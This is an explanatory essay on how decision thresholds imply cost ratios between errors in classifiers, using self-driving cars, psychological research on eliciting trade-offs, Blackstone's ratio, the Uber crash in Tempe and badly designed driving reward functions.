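### The ratio implied by a threshold

The formula *r* = (1 − *t*)/*t* converts any threshold into a ratio, and medical researchers use the same conversion. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that a threshold of 10% means accepting nine false alarms for each correct one. A car that stops at a threshold of 2% has an implied ratio of 49. People who want the ratio stated can therefore reply that every car on the road already has one, and that a carmaker who declines to state it is only hiding it.

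But an implied ratio may be one that nobody chose or endorsed. Bakalar and colleagues use the formula to examine systems whose designers never set a ratio. In their invented example, doctors give chemotherapy to women with at least a 25% chance of cancer and to men with at least a one-in-six chance. The implied ratios are 3 for women and 5 for men, as if it were worse to miss a man's cancer. The doctors may not believe this, and may instead have overestimated the men's risk. The formula gives the ratio that would justify their decisions if they were minimising some cost. Bakalar and colleagues observe that many real systems arrive at their decisions through rules of thumb, inertia and possibly mistakes.

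Making a hard choice doesn't show that the chosen option is better. A carmaker has to pick some threshold, but picking one doesn't show that the ratio it implies is correct, just as becoming an architect doesn't show that architecture is better than medicine.

The implied ratio is still worth calculating and publishing, because the pedestrian faces the same risk whether or not anyone endorses the ratio. The calculation has to use the true share of stop signs among objects at the threshold, since the classifier's outputs may not be calibrated. Few objects have an output exactly at the threshold, so engineers have to include others nearby. Bakalar and colleagues warn that a simple average over these can be too low, because low outputs are often much more common than high ones. They instead fit a line through the nearby cases, giving the closest ones the most weight.

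### Deciding with a range of ratios

People who can't agree on a ratio may still agree on a range. If *r* is between 20 and 500, the threshold is between 1/501 (about 0.2%) and 1/21 (about 4.8%).

| Chance of a stop sign | With *r* = 20 | With *r* = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4.8% | Stop | Stop |
| Between 0.2% and 4.8% | Drive on | Stop |
| Below 0.2% | Drive on | Drive on |

A range of ratios can also be enough to choose between classifiers. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) describes decision curves, which show a classifier's net benefit at each threshold. For the car, net benefit is the share of all objects that are stop signs it stops for, minus 1/*r* times the share that are postboxes it stops for. At a ratio of 50, fifty stops for postboxes cancel out one stop for a stop sign. If one classifier has the higher net benefit at every threshold from 0.2% to 4.8%, the carmaker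 can choose it without settling on a ratio.

For objects between the two thresholds, the car needs another rule. A cautious carmaker could make it stop whenever stopping is the better choice under any ratio in the range. Among objects with a 0.3% chance of being a stop sign, the car would then make about 332 false stops for every real sign, though someone with a ratio of 20 would accept at most 20.

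Another rule is to choose the action with the lowest maximum excess cost, where excess cost is how much more an action is expected to cost than the best action for the true ratio. The object behind the hedge has a 2% chance of being a stop sign, so stopping has an expected cost of 0.98 false stops. Driving on has an expected cost of 0.4 if *r* is 20 and 10 if *r* is 500. The excess cost is therefore at most 0.58 for stopping and 9.02 for driving on, so the car should stop. Whatever the probability of a stop sign, this rule gives the same decisions as a ratio of 260, halfway between 20 and 500. However, if the carmaker measures costs in missed stop signs instead of false stops, the rule gives the same decisions as a ratio of about 38, and the car drives past the object.

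Any rule that makes the car stop above some probability and drive on below it is equivalent to a single ratio. The cautious rule is equivalent to a ratio of 500, and the rule about waste is equivalent to 260 or 38. The car can avoid relying on one ratio only if it has another option besides stopping and driving on.

### Abstaining when the ratios disagree

Eckersley proposes giving high-stakes systems objectives that leave some outcomes unranked. When the objective doesn't settle a choice, the system could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or search harder for a clearly better action, though he admits that no option is ideal. A car that does nothing drives on, as someone with a ratio of 20 would want. Asking the driver fails because people stop paying attention, as Russell said. Choosing at random would make the car stop for half the disputed objects, whether their chance of being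 a stop sign was 0.3% or 4%.

Eckersley also suggests estimating how likely each action is to be the better one, and asking for help unless one is much more likely than the other. But like accuracy, this method ignores how much worse the wrong action would be. A 40% chance that driving on is far worse can matter more than a 60% chance that it is slightly better.

The car can search harder by slowing down for a second look. Suppose, as before, that slowing down is a tenth as bad as a false stop and reveals what the object is. Everyone then prefers slowing down to stopping unless the chance of a stop sign is above 90%. Someone with a ratio of 20 prefers slowing down to driving on when the chance is above 0.5%, and someone with a ratio of 500 does when it is above 0.02%. They now agree about the object behind the hedge but disagree about objects whose chance of being a stop sign is between 0.02%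 and 0.5%, most of which both would previously have driven past.

Less is at stake in the new disagreement. When the car could only stop or drive on, the worst error was to drive past an object just below 4.8% when the true ratio was 500, an avoidable loss equal to about 23 false stops. When the car can also slow down, the worst error is to drive past an object just below 0.5%, and the avoidable loss is equal to about 2.4 false stops.

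The drawback is that the car may slow down very often, because objects with a tiny chance of being a stop sign are common. If it passes 1,000 objects an hour and slows down for 5% of them, it slows down 50 times an hour, which is as bad as five false stops. If the hedge still hides the object when the car looks again, the car has to either stop or drive on, so the carmaker still needs a threshold for those cases.

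## How reliably people state the cost of one mistake against another

Every view of where the cost ratio should come from relies on people's answers. The officials in Philadelphia had to name a number before training, Jeffrey's doctor needs one when she acts, and metric elicitation works only if people's comparisons reflect what they value. Even a range of 20 to 500 is useful only if the people who gave those limits would give similar ones tomorrow, or if the question were worded differently. Psychologists have tested such answers since at least the 1970s, mostly by asking people to choose between everyday things such as cars and apartments. Legal scholars have asked thousands of people to compare convicting an innocent person with acquitting a guilty one.

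### Why the question is hard

Suppose an engineer asks a transport official how many false stops are as bad as one missed stop sign. A false stop delays a car by seconds and a missed stop sign occasionally kills someone, so the official has to weigh short delays against deaths. She also needs to know how often a missed sign leads to a crash. If one in 100 does, and she thinks a crash is as bad as 100,000 false stops, her answer is 1,000. If only one in 1,000 does, her answer is 100, even though her view of how bad a crash is hasn't changed.

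Experience doesn't much help people judge how much worse it is to miss a stop sign than to brake for nothing. Most drivers have braked for nothing many times, but few have run a stop sign and hit someone. The harm also varies between junctions, so a single ratio has to average over school streets and farm tracks they have never seen. They may be sure that missing the sign is worse and still have no idea whether it is 50 or 5,000 times worse.

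Specialists also have trouble stating these costs. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), the statistician David Hand notes that the relative costs of mistakes may be unknown and may change over time. He quotes Provost and Fawcett, who wrote that the best trade-offs between costs and benefits "seldom are known precisely", with fraud detection as one example. Hand and a colleague had found that most studies comparing classification methods assumed equal costs. He calls this choice arbitrary and suspects it is rarely the right one.

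Hand's own example shows how hard it is to avoid a convention. He used records of personal loans from a British bank, where 8.86% of customers turned out to be bad risks, and weighted mistakes on each class in inverse proportion to its size. Like balancing a dataset, this sets the cost ratio by how rare one class is, so misjudging a bad customer counts as about ten times as costly as misjudging a good one, whatever the bank actually loses.

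### Importance without amounts

In *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (2002), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney lists 12 mistakes that people often make when they weigh one objective against another. He defines a value trade-off as how much someone must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another, so stating one requires amounts for both the gain and the loss. "Safety is ten times as important as convenience" gives neither amount, so an engineer can't turn it into a cost ratio.

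Suppose the official divides 100 points between safety and convenience to show how much each should count when she compares two classifiers. One misses five more stop signs and the other makes 500 more false stops. If she gives 50 points to each, she is treating five missed stop signs as equal to 500 false stops, which is a ratio of 100. In general,

*r* = (points for safety ÷ points for convenience) × (difference in false stops ÷ difference in missed stop signs).

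Suppose the difference in false stops is 5,000 instead of 500. If her ratio is still 100, she should give about 91 points to convenience and 9 to safety, because the false stops are now ten times as bad as the five missed signs. But safety and convenience matter as much to her as before, so she may well say 50 and 50 again. The formula then gives a ratio of 1,000.

People do make this mistake. When von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied the range of outcomes in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, people changed their weights in the right direction but by too little, with both methods tested. Their index of adjustment, which is 1 for full adjustment and 0 for none, ranged from 0.17 to 0.75 and averaged 0.34, according to Monat (2009) in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*. Monat elsewhere describes the same adjustments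 as typically half of what they should be, so the size of the shortfall is less certain than its direction. If the official made a third of the necessary change, she would give convenience about 64 points, and her answers would imply a ratio of about 570.

Monat's review also describes a 1976 experiment in which students judged other students' performance from their mid-term and final exam grades. The weights they gave the two exams did not change with how widely the scores varied. The review reports that Beattie and Baron found that the range did not affect the weights in five of their six experiments.

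Monat shows how this can lead to a bad decision, using a buyer who cares mainly about price.

| | Price | Miles per gallon | Performance (0–10) | Style (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's weight | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Accord | $16,100 | 26 | 8 | 7 |
| Saturn | $16,000 | 23 | 5 | 5 |
| Cavalier | $15,900 | 22 | 5 | 4 |

A common procedure rescales each column so that the best car gets 10 and the worst gets 0. With the buyer's weights, the Cavalier then scores 7.0, the Saturn 4.1 and the Accord 3.0. The buyer gets the least attractive car to save $200, because the rescaling treats $200 as if it were the largest price difference imaginable. Fully adjusting for the range would cut the weight on price to about 18%, and the Accord would win easily. With an index of 0.62, which is high by the standards of these studies, price would keep about 51% of the weight and the Cavalier would still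 win, by 5.1 to 4.9. Monat chose the numbers to produce this result, and he accepts that poor adjustment often doesn't change the final decision.

A more charitable explanation is that people have a plausible range in mind when they state a weight, and see no reason to change it when someone alters the options slightly. *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) reached this conclusion from two experiments. If so, the official's 50 points describe a typical trade-off between safety and convenience, and the engineer still gets the wrong ratio because he reads them as a statement about 5,000 false stops.

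Beattie and Baron found substantial sensitivity in only one experiment, which used invented scales for leadership and interpersonal skills that the participants couldn't connect to anything they knew. People may rely on the numbers in front of them when they have nothing else to judge by. This is a concern for the stop sign example, since hardly anyone knows how many signs a self-driving car normally misses in a year. An official might treat five missed signs as many or few depending on what else is in the table.

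### Choosing and matching

Metric elicitation avoids some of these problems because it shows people the amounts and asks them only to choose. But people who choose between two options often reveal a different trade-off from people who fill in a missing number to make the options equally good, a task called matching.

Suppose classifier A misses 10 stop signs and makes 500 false stops, while classifier B misses only 5 signs. The engineer asks the official how many false stops B would have to make for the two to be equally good. She says 800, so she would accept 300 extra false stops to avoid five missed signs, which makes one missed sign as bad as 60 false stops. If B makes 1,000 false stops, she should therefore prefer A. But when offered that choice, she may pick B because it misses fewer signs, which implies that she considers one missed sign worse than 100 false stops.

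Tversky, Sattath and Slovic established this gap between choosing and matching in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988, reprinted 2012). People are more likely to favour the option that is better on the most important attribute when they choose than when they match. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, Fischer and Hawkins found the same pattern with a wider set of tasks, using options that differed in two respects, such as price and quality. Judging how strongly one prefers an option gave results like choosing, stating its value in money gave results like matching, and rating it on a scale gave results in between.

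Psychologists disagree about the cause. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that the gap comes from the purpose of the task, with people giving the most important attribute more weight when they are trying to tell options apart than when they are trying to make them equal. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) ran three experiments with gambles, in which people either rated how attractive each gamble was or said what they would pay for it. The order of preference changed with the type of answer, but the data didn't fit Tversky and colleagues' theory. Mellers and colleagues proposed instead that people use a different process to reach each type of answer.

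If safety is the most important attribute for most people, methods based on choices should produce higher ratios than methods that ask for a number. This would affect Hiranandani and colleagues' search, and probably also attempts to infer a ratio from how people drive. The official could answer every comparison consistently and still end up with a ratio she would reject if asked for a number. Repeating the questions helps with slips, but here it would only confirm the higher ratio.

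Many psychologists would doubt that she has a real ratio, because they think people construct many of their preferences while answering. On this account, the questions partly shaped both of her answers, 60 and "more than 100", and the engineer has to decide which question is closer to the decision the car will make.

### Ten guilty people and one innocent

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is at least 10/11, or about 91%. If the two are equally bad, 50% is enough.

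The officials in Philadelphia also settled on ten to one, but they considered a missed case worse than a false alarm. The two ratios are compatible because a false alarm in Philadelphia led to extra supervision, while a false conviction can put an innocent person in prison for life.

Since 1985, the General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, has occasionally asked whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to let a guilty person go free. About three quarters of those who chose said that convicting an innocent person was worse, which long seemed to show that the public agreed with Blackstone. Garrett and Mitchell (2023), in *Error Aversions and Due Process*, suspected that the question gave a misleading picture of public opinion, because many people had refused to choose. In seven studies, they asked more than 12,000 people which error does more harm to society,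 and let them answer that the two are equally bad.

| Answer | General Social Survey | Garrett and Mitchell |
|---|---|---|
| Convicting an innocent person is worse | 74% | 25% |
| The two are equally bad | Not offered | 61% |
| Letting a guilty person go free is worse | 26% | 14% |

The surveys also differed in wording and recruitment, so the extra option may not explain the whole difference. But the same pattern appeared among Democrats, Republicans and independents, and also when Garrett and Mitchell asked people to imagine serving on a jury in particular cases, from murder to drunk driving.

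It is less clear what people mean by "equally bad". In an earlier study, Garrett and Mitchell asked 689 people to rate the seriousness of false convictions and false acquittals from 1 to 6. The averages were 5.78 and 5.10, and 48% gave both errors the same rating. For each error, most people chose the maximum, so the scale couldn't distinguish someone who thought the two equally bad from someone who thought both terrible but one ten times worse.

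Someone might also say "equally bad" because she can't compare the two errors, or doesn't want to. Changing one option slightly could show whether she considers them exactly equal. If she does, she should agree that freeing two guilty people is worse than convicting one innocent person.

Garrett and Mitchell tried to measure the strength of people's views by asking them to divide 100 wrong verdicts between false convictions and false acquittals. The average split was 39 to 61, and the most common answer was 50 of each. These answers can't serve as cost ratios. Someone who considers a false conviction even slightly worse should choose 100 false acquittals, since replacing any false conviction with a false acquittal reduces the total harm. Someone who considers the errors equally bad has no reason to prefer any split. People who chose 50 of each may have wanted to be fair to both sides, which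 is little evidence of how harmful they consider each error.

In another version, people said how much extra tax they would pay each year to reduce each kind of error. On average, they offered $69.49 more to reduce false convictions than to reduce the other error, but most would pay either nothing or the same amount for both. People weren't told how many errors the money would prevent, so their answers don't show how much they would pay to prevent one error of either kind.

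In a Texas court case, a defence lawyer asked 61 prospective jurors whether they agreed with Blackstone's ratio, which holds that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer, and 49 said no. Their answers are hard to interpret because, as the appeal court pointed out, the jurors might have thought ten was too high or too low, or might have objected to accepting any errors at all.

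The public's disagreement with Blackstone needn't be a mistake, either. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (Epps, 2015) examines the usual arguments for strongly preferring false acquittals to false convictions and concludes that none is fully persuasive. Lawyers mostly accept the principle, but they learn it in their first year of training.

### What people say and what they do

These answers have some connection to behaviour. In one of the studies that Garrett and Mitchell describe, mock jurors chose one of three answers to a simple question about which error was worse, and all received the same evidence. Of those who had said that false acquittals were worse, 58% voted to convict, compared with 25% of those who had said that false convictions were worse.

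The difference may partly reflect beliefs about the facts, and it doesn't reveal anyone's cost ratio. People who worried most about false convictions also thought they were more common and said the law gave defendants too little protection. A juror's verdict, like a driver's decision to stop, depends on both beliefs and costs, and the two are hard to separate.

Asking jurors for a threshold instead of a ratio doesn't solve the problem. Garrett and Mitchell cite research in which people's interpretations of "beyond reasonable doubt" ranged from a probability of about 50% to 100%. Small disagreements matter near the top of the scale, because a threshold of 90% implies that a false conviction is 9 times as bad as a false acquittal, while 99% implies that it is 99 times as bad. An engineer who asks for a decision threshold for stop signs has the same difficulty near the bottom of the scale, where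 1% and 2% probably feel much the same to most people but imply ratios of 99 and 49.

Garrett, Mitchell and two colleagues have continued this work in an article due to appear in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent* describes an experiment in which people read about a burglary trial. In one version, the defence lawyer reminded the jurors of Blackstone's principle, but the reminder has not so far changed the verdicts of people already inclined to convict. Their attitudes seem fairly stable, at least when a lawyer's reminder is the only pressure to change.

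When the researchers looked at decisions outside the courtroom, people's views of the two errors affected whether, as eyewitnesses, they would identify a suspect, but had little to do with whether they would call the police about a stranger trying a door at night. A ratio that predicts someone's decisions in one setting may therefore not predict them in another, even when both involve the same two harms. A carmaker should be cautious about assuming that a ratio people gave in a quiet interview describes what they want at a junction.

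### Judging a classifier by watching it

Engineers could avoid asking people about ratios by letting them use a classifier and then asking how good it was. The experiment in *How Accurate Does It Feel?* shows a difficulty with this. Participants read 30 sentences from product descriptions, each labelled as being about a jacket or a laptop, and decided whether each label was correct. Three groups of 45 people saw the same sentences with eight wrong labels, so the labels were 73% accurate in every group. The groups differed only in where the mistakes were.

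| Sentences with the wrong labels | Accuracy that participants estimated | Number of mistakes this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, such as one that mentions pockets and a hood | 66% | About 10 |
| Difficult | 73% | About 8 |
| Impossible, such as one about buying "a new cheap one" | 78% | About 7 |

Participants overestimated the number of mistakes when the mistakes were obvious and underestimated the number when the mistakes were hard to spot. Some said they accepted the label when they weren't sure. In the group with mistakes on impossible sentences, participants agreed with 67% of the labels on those sentences, although only 20% of those labels were correct.

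All the mistakes in this experiment were equally harmless, so it doesn't measure how people weigh one mistake against another. But it suggests that people could confuse how obvious a mistake is with how bad it is. Passengers will probably judge a test car more harshly for driving past a stop sign in plain view than for missing one behind a hedge, though a pedestrian at the junction is in equal danger either way. Passengers also feel every false stop, but may never notice a missed sign if no other traffic is around. An estimate based on their complaints could easily understate how much worse a missed sign is than a false stop.

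Engineers also can't assume that people dislike the same kind of mistake everywhere. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* describes a study by Kocielnik and colleagues of a program that found meeting requests in emails and put them in a calendar. Users thought the program was more accurate when it was set to avoid missing meetings, even if that meant adding some that didn't exist. Other researchers had argued that users generally object more to false alarms than to missed cases.

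### What better questions achieve

Defenders of stated costs can point out that many of these failures come from poor questions. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three ways of asking for weights in two experiments. Monat reports the results on the index that equals 1 when people adjust fully to the amounts at stake.

| Method | What the person does | Index |
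|---|---|---|
| Direct importance | Rates how important each attribute is | 0.12 |
| Swing weighting | Compares the improvement from worst to best on each attribute | 0.62 |
| Trade-off | Says how much of one attribute is worth a given amount of another | 0.63 to 0.78 |

Asking about specific improvements instead of general importance thus moved people from almost no adjustment to well over half of the correct one. Fischer's explanation is that people adjust their weights to the amounts when the task makes them compare amounts across attributes. Von Nitzsch and Weber also found a smaller bias when they calculated the weights by regression than when people stated the ratios directly.

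Monat is less impressed, since every method in his review still fell short of full adjustment. He proposes leaving people's importance weights alone and instead setting the scale so that 0 and 10 stand for the worst and best outcomes a person can reasonably imagine, rather than the worst and best on offer. In his example, the $200 difference between the cars would then count as small. This might work well for car prices, which buyers know something about. But with missed stop signs, the official would have to imagine the worst plausible classifier, and her weights would depend on how bad she imagined it.

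The index also measures only whether people respond properly to a change in the amounts. Someone could adjust perfectly while always answering as if the ratio were 1,000, even if she would prefer 100 after thinking about what 1,000 means on a busy road. The trade-off method is also a form of matching, so its better score doesn't show whether people's matches or their choices are the better guide.

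Consistency checks can catch some of these problems. Von Winterfeldt, Eppel and Borcherding had 200 people weigh the considerations in choosing a site for nuclear waste, using four different methods. They checked whether each person's numbers agreed with that person's ranking and whether different methods produced similar weights. An engineer could do the same with the official. If she says that missing a stop sign is as bad as missing 10 give-way signs, and that missing a give-way sign is as bad as 10 false stops, then missing a stop sign should be as bad as 100 false stops. If she answers 20 when asked directly, she needs to reconsider at least one of her three answers. The check doesn't show which one, and she could pass it just by remembering her earlier answers.

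She may also be able to give a range with more confidence than a number, and for many objects a range is enough. The engineer can get one by asking her both a matching question and a choosing question and using the answers as its ends. If matching gives a cost ratio of 60 and choosing gives 150, the decision threshold lies between about 0.7% and 1.6%, and the kind of question he asked matters only for objects whose predicted probability falls in that band.

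## What a wrong cost ratio does in practice

If an engineer gives a car a ratio of 60 when the official would prefer 150, the mistake won't affect what the car does at most junctions. A wrong ratio changes the car's decision only when the probability of a stop sign falls between the threshold the car uses and the one that follows from the right ratio.

Suppose missing a stop sign is 1,000 times as costly as a false stop, but the engineer sets the ratio to 10. The object behind the hedge has a 2% chance of being a stop sign, so the car drives on. The expected cost of driving on is 20 false stops, compared with 0.98 for stopping, so the wrong ratio adds 19.02. If the right ratio is 10 and the engineer uses 1,000, the car stops at an expected cost of 0.98, compared with 0.2 for driving on, so the wrong ratio adds only 0.78.

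These figures seem to show that it is much safer to guess too high than too low, but they depend on the 2%.

| Chance of a stop sign | Added cost of using 10 when 1,000 is right | Added cost of using 1,000 when 10 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15% | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 2% | 19.02 | 0.78 |
| 8% | 79.08 | 0.12 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 |

The two errors do about equal harm when an object has a 0.2% chance of being a stop sign. Just below that, guessing the ratio too high does more harm. Objects with a very small chance are probably far more common. If the car passes fifty objects with a 0.15% chance for every one with a 2% chance, the low ratio adds about 44 false stops in total and the high ratio adds about 50.

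The comparison also depends on the unit of cost, as the average of two ratios did. If we measure cost in missed signs instead of false stops, then for the object with a 2% chance, using 10 when 1,000 is right adds 0.019 to the expected cost. Using 1,000 when 10 is right adds 0.078, about four times as much.

Measuring costs in false stops also lets us calculate the most that a wrong ratio can add to the cost for any single object. If the ratio is ten times too high, the added cost stays below 0.9 false stops, because the only extra mistakes are unnecessary stops. If it is ten times too low, the added cost can approach 9 false stops. An error of 10% in either direction adds at most about a tenth of a false stop, and only for the few objects between the two thresholds. Getting the order of magnitude right therefore matters much more than getting the exact number.

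### Costs that nobody publishes

Engineers sometimes don't know even the order of magnitude of the cost ratio. In chip inspection, missing a defect costs more than flagging a sound chip, but the actual costs aren't public. A study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Addressing misclassification costs in machine learning through asymmetric loss functions* (Barnes and Henn, 2023), therefore calculated the total cost of mistakes for ratios that differed by orders of magnitude and for thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. It used public datasets in place of industrial images.

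One study compared ordinary and weighted cross-entropy with asymmetric focal losses, which reduce the loss on easy examples and treat the two classes differently. The best loss depended on the cost ratio. At a threshold of 0.5, a scaled version of the asymmetric loss gave the lowest total cost once the ratio reached 16. At thresholds from 0.1 up to 0.5, the unscaled version reduced the total cost when the ratio was above 128. Over part of the range, the asymmetric losses gave a total cost 15% to 40% lower than weighted cross-entropy did. An engineer who thinks the ratio is 20 when it is 200 may therefore pick the wrong training method as well as the wrong threshold.

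The study provides less evidence about costs applied after training. With calibrated probabilities, the best threshold for a ratio of 128 is about 0.8%, which is lower than any that Barnes and Henn tried. At high ratios, they therefore never tested an ordinary network at its best threshold.

A company can also publish a ratio without giving its reasons. The truck maker Scania released a dataset for predicting faults, with a cost of 10 for a false alarm and 500 for a missed fault. According to *Deep Learning with Dynamically Weighted Loss Function for Sensor-Based Prognostics*, the origin of these values is unexplained. Suppose one classifier makes 500 false alarms and misses 20 faults, while another makes 1,500 false alarms and misses 5. At Scania's ratio of 50, the first has the lower cost, 15,000 against 17,500. If a missed fault really costs 1,000, the second is better, at 20,000 against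 25,000. Researchers who compete on the dataset can't tell whether they are ranking their classifiers in the right order.

### The crash in Tempe

A wrong cost ratio is only one possible cause of a self-driving car's bad decision. To tell whether the ratio was at fault, an investigator needs to know what probability the system assigned to the danger. If the system assigned a 40% probability to a stop sign being there and the car drove on, it treated a missed sign as less than 1.5 times as bad as a false stop, and almost everyone would call that ratio wrong. If it assigned a probability of 0.01% when the sign was in plain view, only a ratio of 9,999 or more would have made the car stop, so the fault is in the system's perception.

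On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it never predicted her path correctly.

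This part of the evidence suggests a problem with perception. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", and Herzberg was crossing away from a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that whenever the classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and lost the record of her movement. While it classified her as an unknown object, it treated her as stationary. A higher cost ratio would have helped little as long as the system estimated almost no chance of a collision.

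By the last 1.2 seconds, the system had determined that a collision was imminent and that its normal braking could not prevent it. Uber's design ruled out emergency braking that would only make a crash less severe, and left the response to the human operator. Uber said it disabled emergency braking under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, as quoted by Streetsblog USA (2018). IEEE Spectrum describes a feature called "action suppression", which Uber's engineers had added to avoid unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. They had weighed needless braking against a failure to brake, though none of these accounts includes a ratio.

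Suppose the engineers prevent the system from braking even when it is 90% sure that it needs to. They are then acting as if needless braking were more than nine times as bad as failing to brake for a person, and hardly anyone would defend that ratio.

However, they were relying on the operator to brake. If failing to brake is 1,000 times as bad as braking needlessly when nobody steps in, an operator who steps in 99 times out of 100 reduces the effective ratio to 10. To justify suppressing the brakes when there is a 90% chance that braking is needed, the operator would have to fail less than once in 9,000 times.

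The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB found that Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked on the one who remained. Uber's engineers may have had an ordinary view of how bad it is to hit someone and still chosen a bad rule because they overestimated how often the operator would step in.

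The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had turned off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking during tests, and made them available again after the crash. The evidence suggests that perception was the problem for most of the 5.6 seconds and that something like a wrong cost ratio was the problem at the end, but the investigators did not name either as the main cause.

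### School buses, a billboard and needless braking

In 2025 and 2026, driverless taxis run by the company Waymo passed stopped school buses, and the NTSB opened an investigation. A car might do this because its software misses the bus's flashing lights, or because it wrongly predicts that the bus is about to leave. The car might also drive on despite detecting a real chance that it has to wait, because its makers set the cost of waiting too high. Only this last case involves a wrong cost ratio. All three look the same to a bystander, so the behaviour alone doesn't show which one occurred.

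The case also raises the question of whether people would accept any ratio that averages over all situations. On the newsletter of Koopman, who writes about automated vehicle safety, a reader supported the NTSB's investigation but asked whether cars that were worse in a few rare situations would be worth accepting if they saved many lives overall. Koopman replied that it will take years to learn how safe such cars are on average. Until then, he expects society to demand that they be compared with human drivers one incident at a time. A carmaker that minimises expected cost can offset a passed school bus against thousands of smoother journeys, but people who judge each incident by itself won't accept that, however carefully the carmaker chose the ratio.

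Cars also stop when they shouldn't. In April 2021, Tesla owner Andy Weedman reported that his Model 3 kept braking on the same stretch of road while its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was on. Futurism reported that the car was reacting to a large stop sign printed on a billboard. In a video he posted, the car slowed from 35 miles per hour to a stop in the middle of the road.

The evidence points to an error of perception, not to Tesla having set the cost of a missed sign too high. The billboard did show a stop sign, and the system failed to recognise that it was only a picture. If the system gave it a 95% chance of being real, the car would have driven on only with a threshold above 95%, which means treating a false stop as more than 19 times as bad as a missed sign. With that threshold, it would also drive past many real signs. Tesla could instead train the system to ignore signs on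 billboards, but the car website Jalopnik, cited by Futurism, warns that it might then ignore real signs too. The remedy is to make the system better at telling real signs from pictures of them.

Regulators can limit both kinds of mistake without choosing a cost ratio. Under the US rule on automatic emergency braking, a car must brake in tests where a crash is imminent and must not brake hard in tests where there is no danger, so a system that always brakes or never brakes would fail.

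A carmaker that passes both still has a lot of freedom. If the tests use obvious hazards and obviously harmless scenes, cars with thresholds of 1% and 5% could both pass, although their implied ratios are 99 and 19. They would behave differently only in doubtful cases. The rule therefore gives little evidence about which ratio is right, but it can keep cars with the worst ratios off the road.

### Reward functions that accept crashes

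A wrong ratio is easier to find by examining a system's objective than by investigating its accidents. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines the objectives in 19 publications on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as many points as possible. A reward function determines the points, for example by adding some for speed and subtracting some for a crash. It therefore contains a ratio between crashing and not getting anywhere, even if its designers never thought of one.

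Knox and colleagues studied ten of the publications closely, and for nine they could estimate the total points for three simple drives. In the first, the car reaches its destination. In the second, it stays parked, and in the third, it drives well until it crashes halfway.

Chen and two colleagues published one of the reward functions in 2019. A car driving at 5 metres per second earns 5 points every tenth of a second, minus 0.1 for the time. If it crashes, it loses 10 points, plus 1 for leaving the lane. It can therefore make up for a crash with less than a quarter of a second of normal driving.

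Isele and colleagues published a reward function in 2018 for a car crossing an intersection. The car loses 0.01 points every fifth of a second, loses 10 points for a crash, and earns 1 point for reaching the other side.

| | Chen's reward function | Isele's reward function |
|---|---|---|
| The car reaches its destination | 1,225 | 0.8 |
| The car stays parked | −50 | −1 |
| The car crashes halfway | 601.5 | −10.1 |

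With Chen's reward function, a car that is certain to crash halfway should still set off, because it earns far more than it would by staying parked. Knox and colleagues found this preference in seven of the nine reward functions, though one of the seven was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

Isele's reward function puts the three drives in the right order, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk it would accept. If *p* is the chance of a successful crossing, driving is exactly as good as staying parked when

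0.8*p* − 10.1(1 − *p*) = −1.

This gives *p* = 9.1/10.9, or about 83.5%, so the car should attempt the crossing even if it crashes about one time in six. Compared with staying parked, a crash loses 9.1 points and a successful crossing gains 1.8, so under this reward function a crash is only about five times as bad as a missed crossing. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so the reward function favours driving even at one crash for every 0.11 km.

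Under the other reward function with the right order, by Cai and colleagues, a crash every 1.02 km would be acceptable. Knox and colleagues compared this with their estimate of how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 have collisions that the police record. Even under Cai's reward function, the strictest of the nine, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as these teenagers would be acceptable.

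By that estimate, drunk teenage drivers crash roughly once every 2,000 km, which is the distance covered in 100,000 crossings of a 20-metre intersection. To hold a self-driving car to the same standard, Isele's reward function would have to penalize a crash about 100,000 times as heavily as a missed crossing, instead of five times.

Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds and route lengths, but the gaps are so large that moderate errors wouldn't change the conclusion. A bad reward function means that a car crashing this often would have been acceptable under the designers' scoring, not that the trained car did crash this often. The calculation involves no camera or classifier, so these results are clearer evidence of a wrong ratio than any of the road incidents are.

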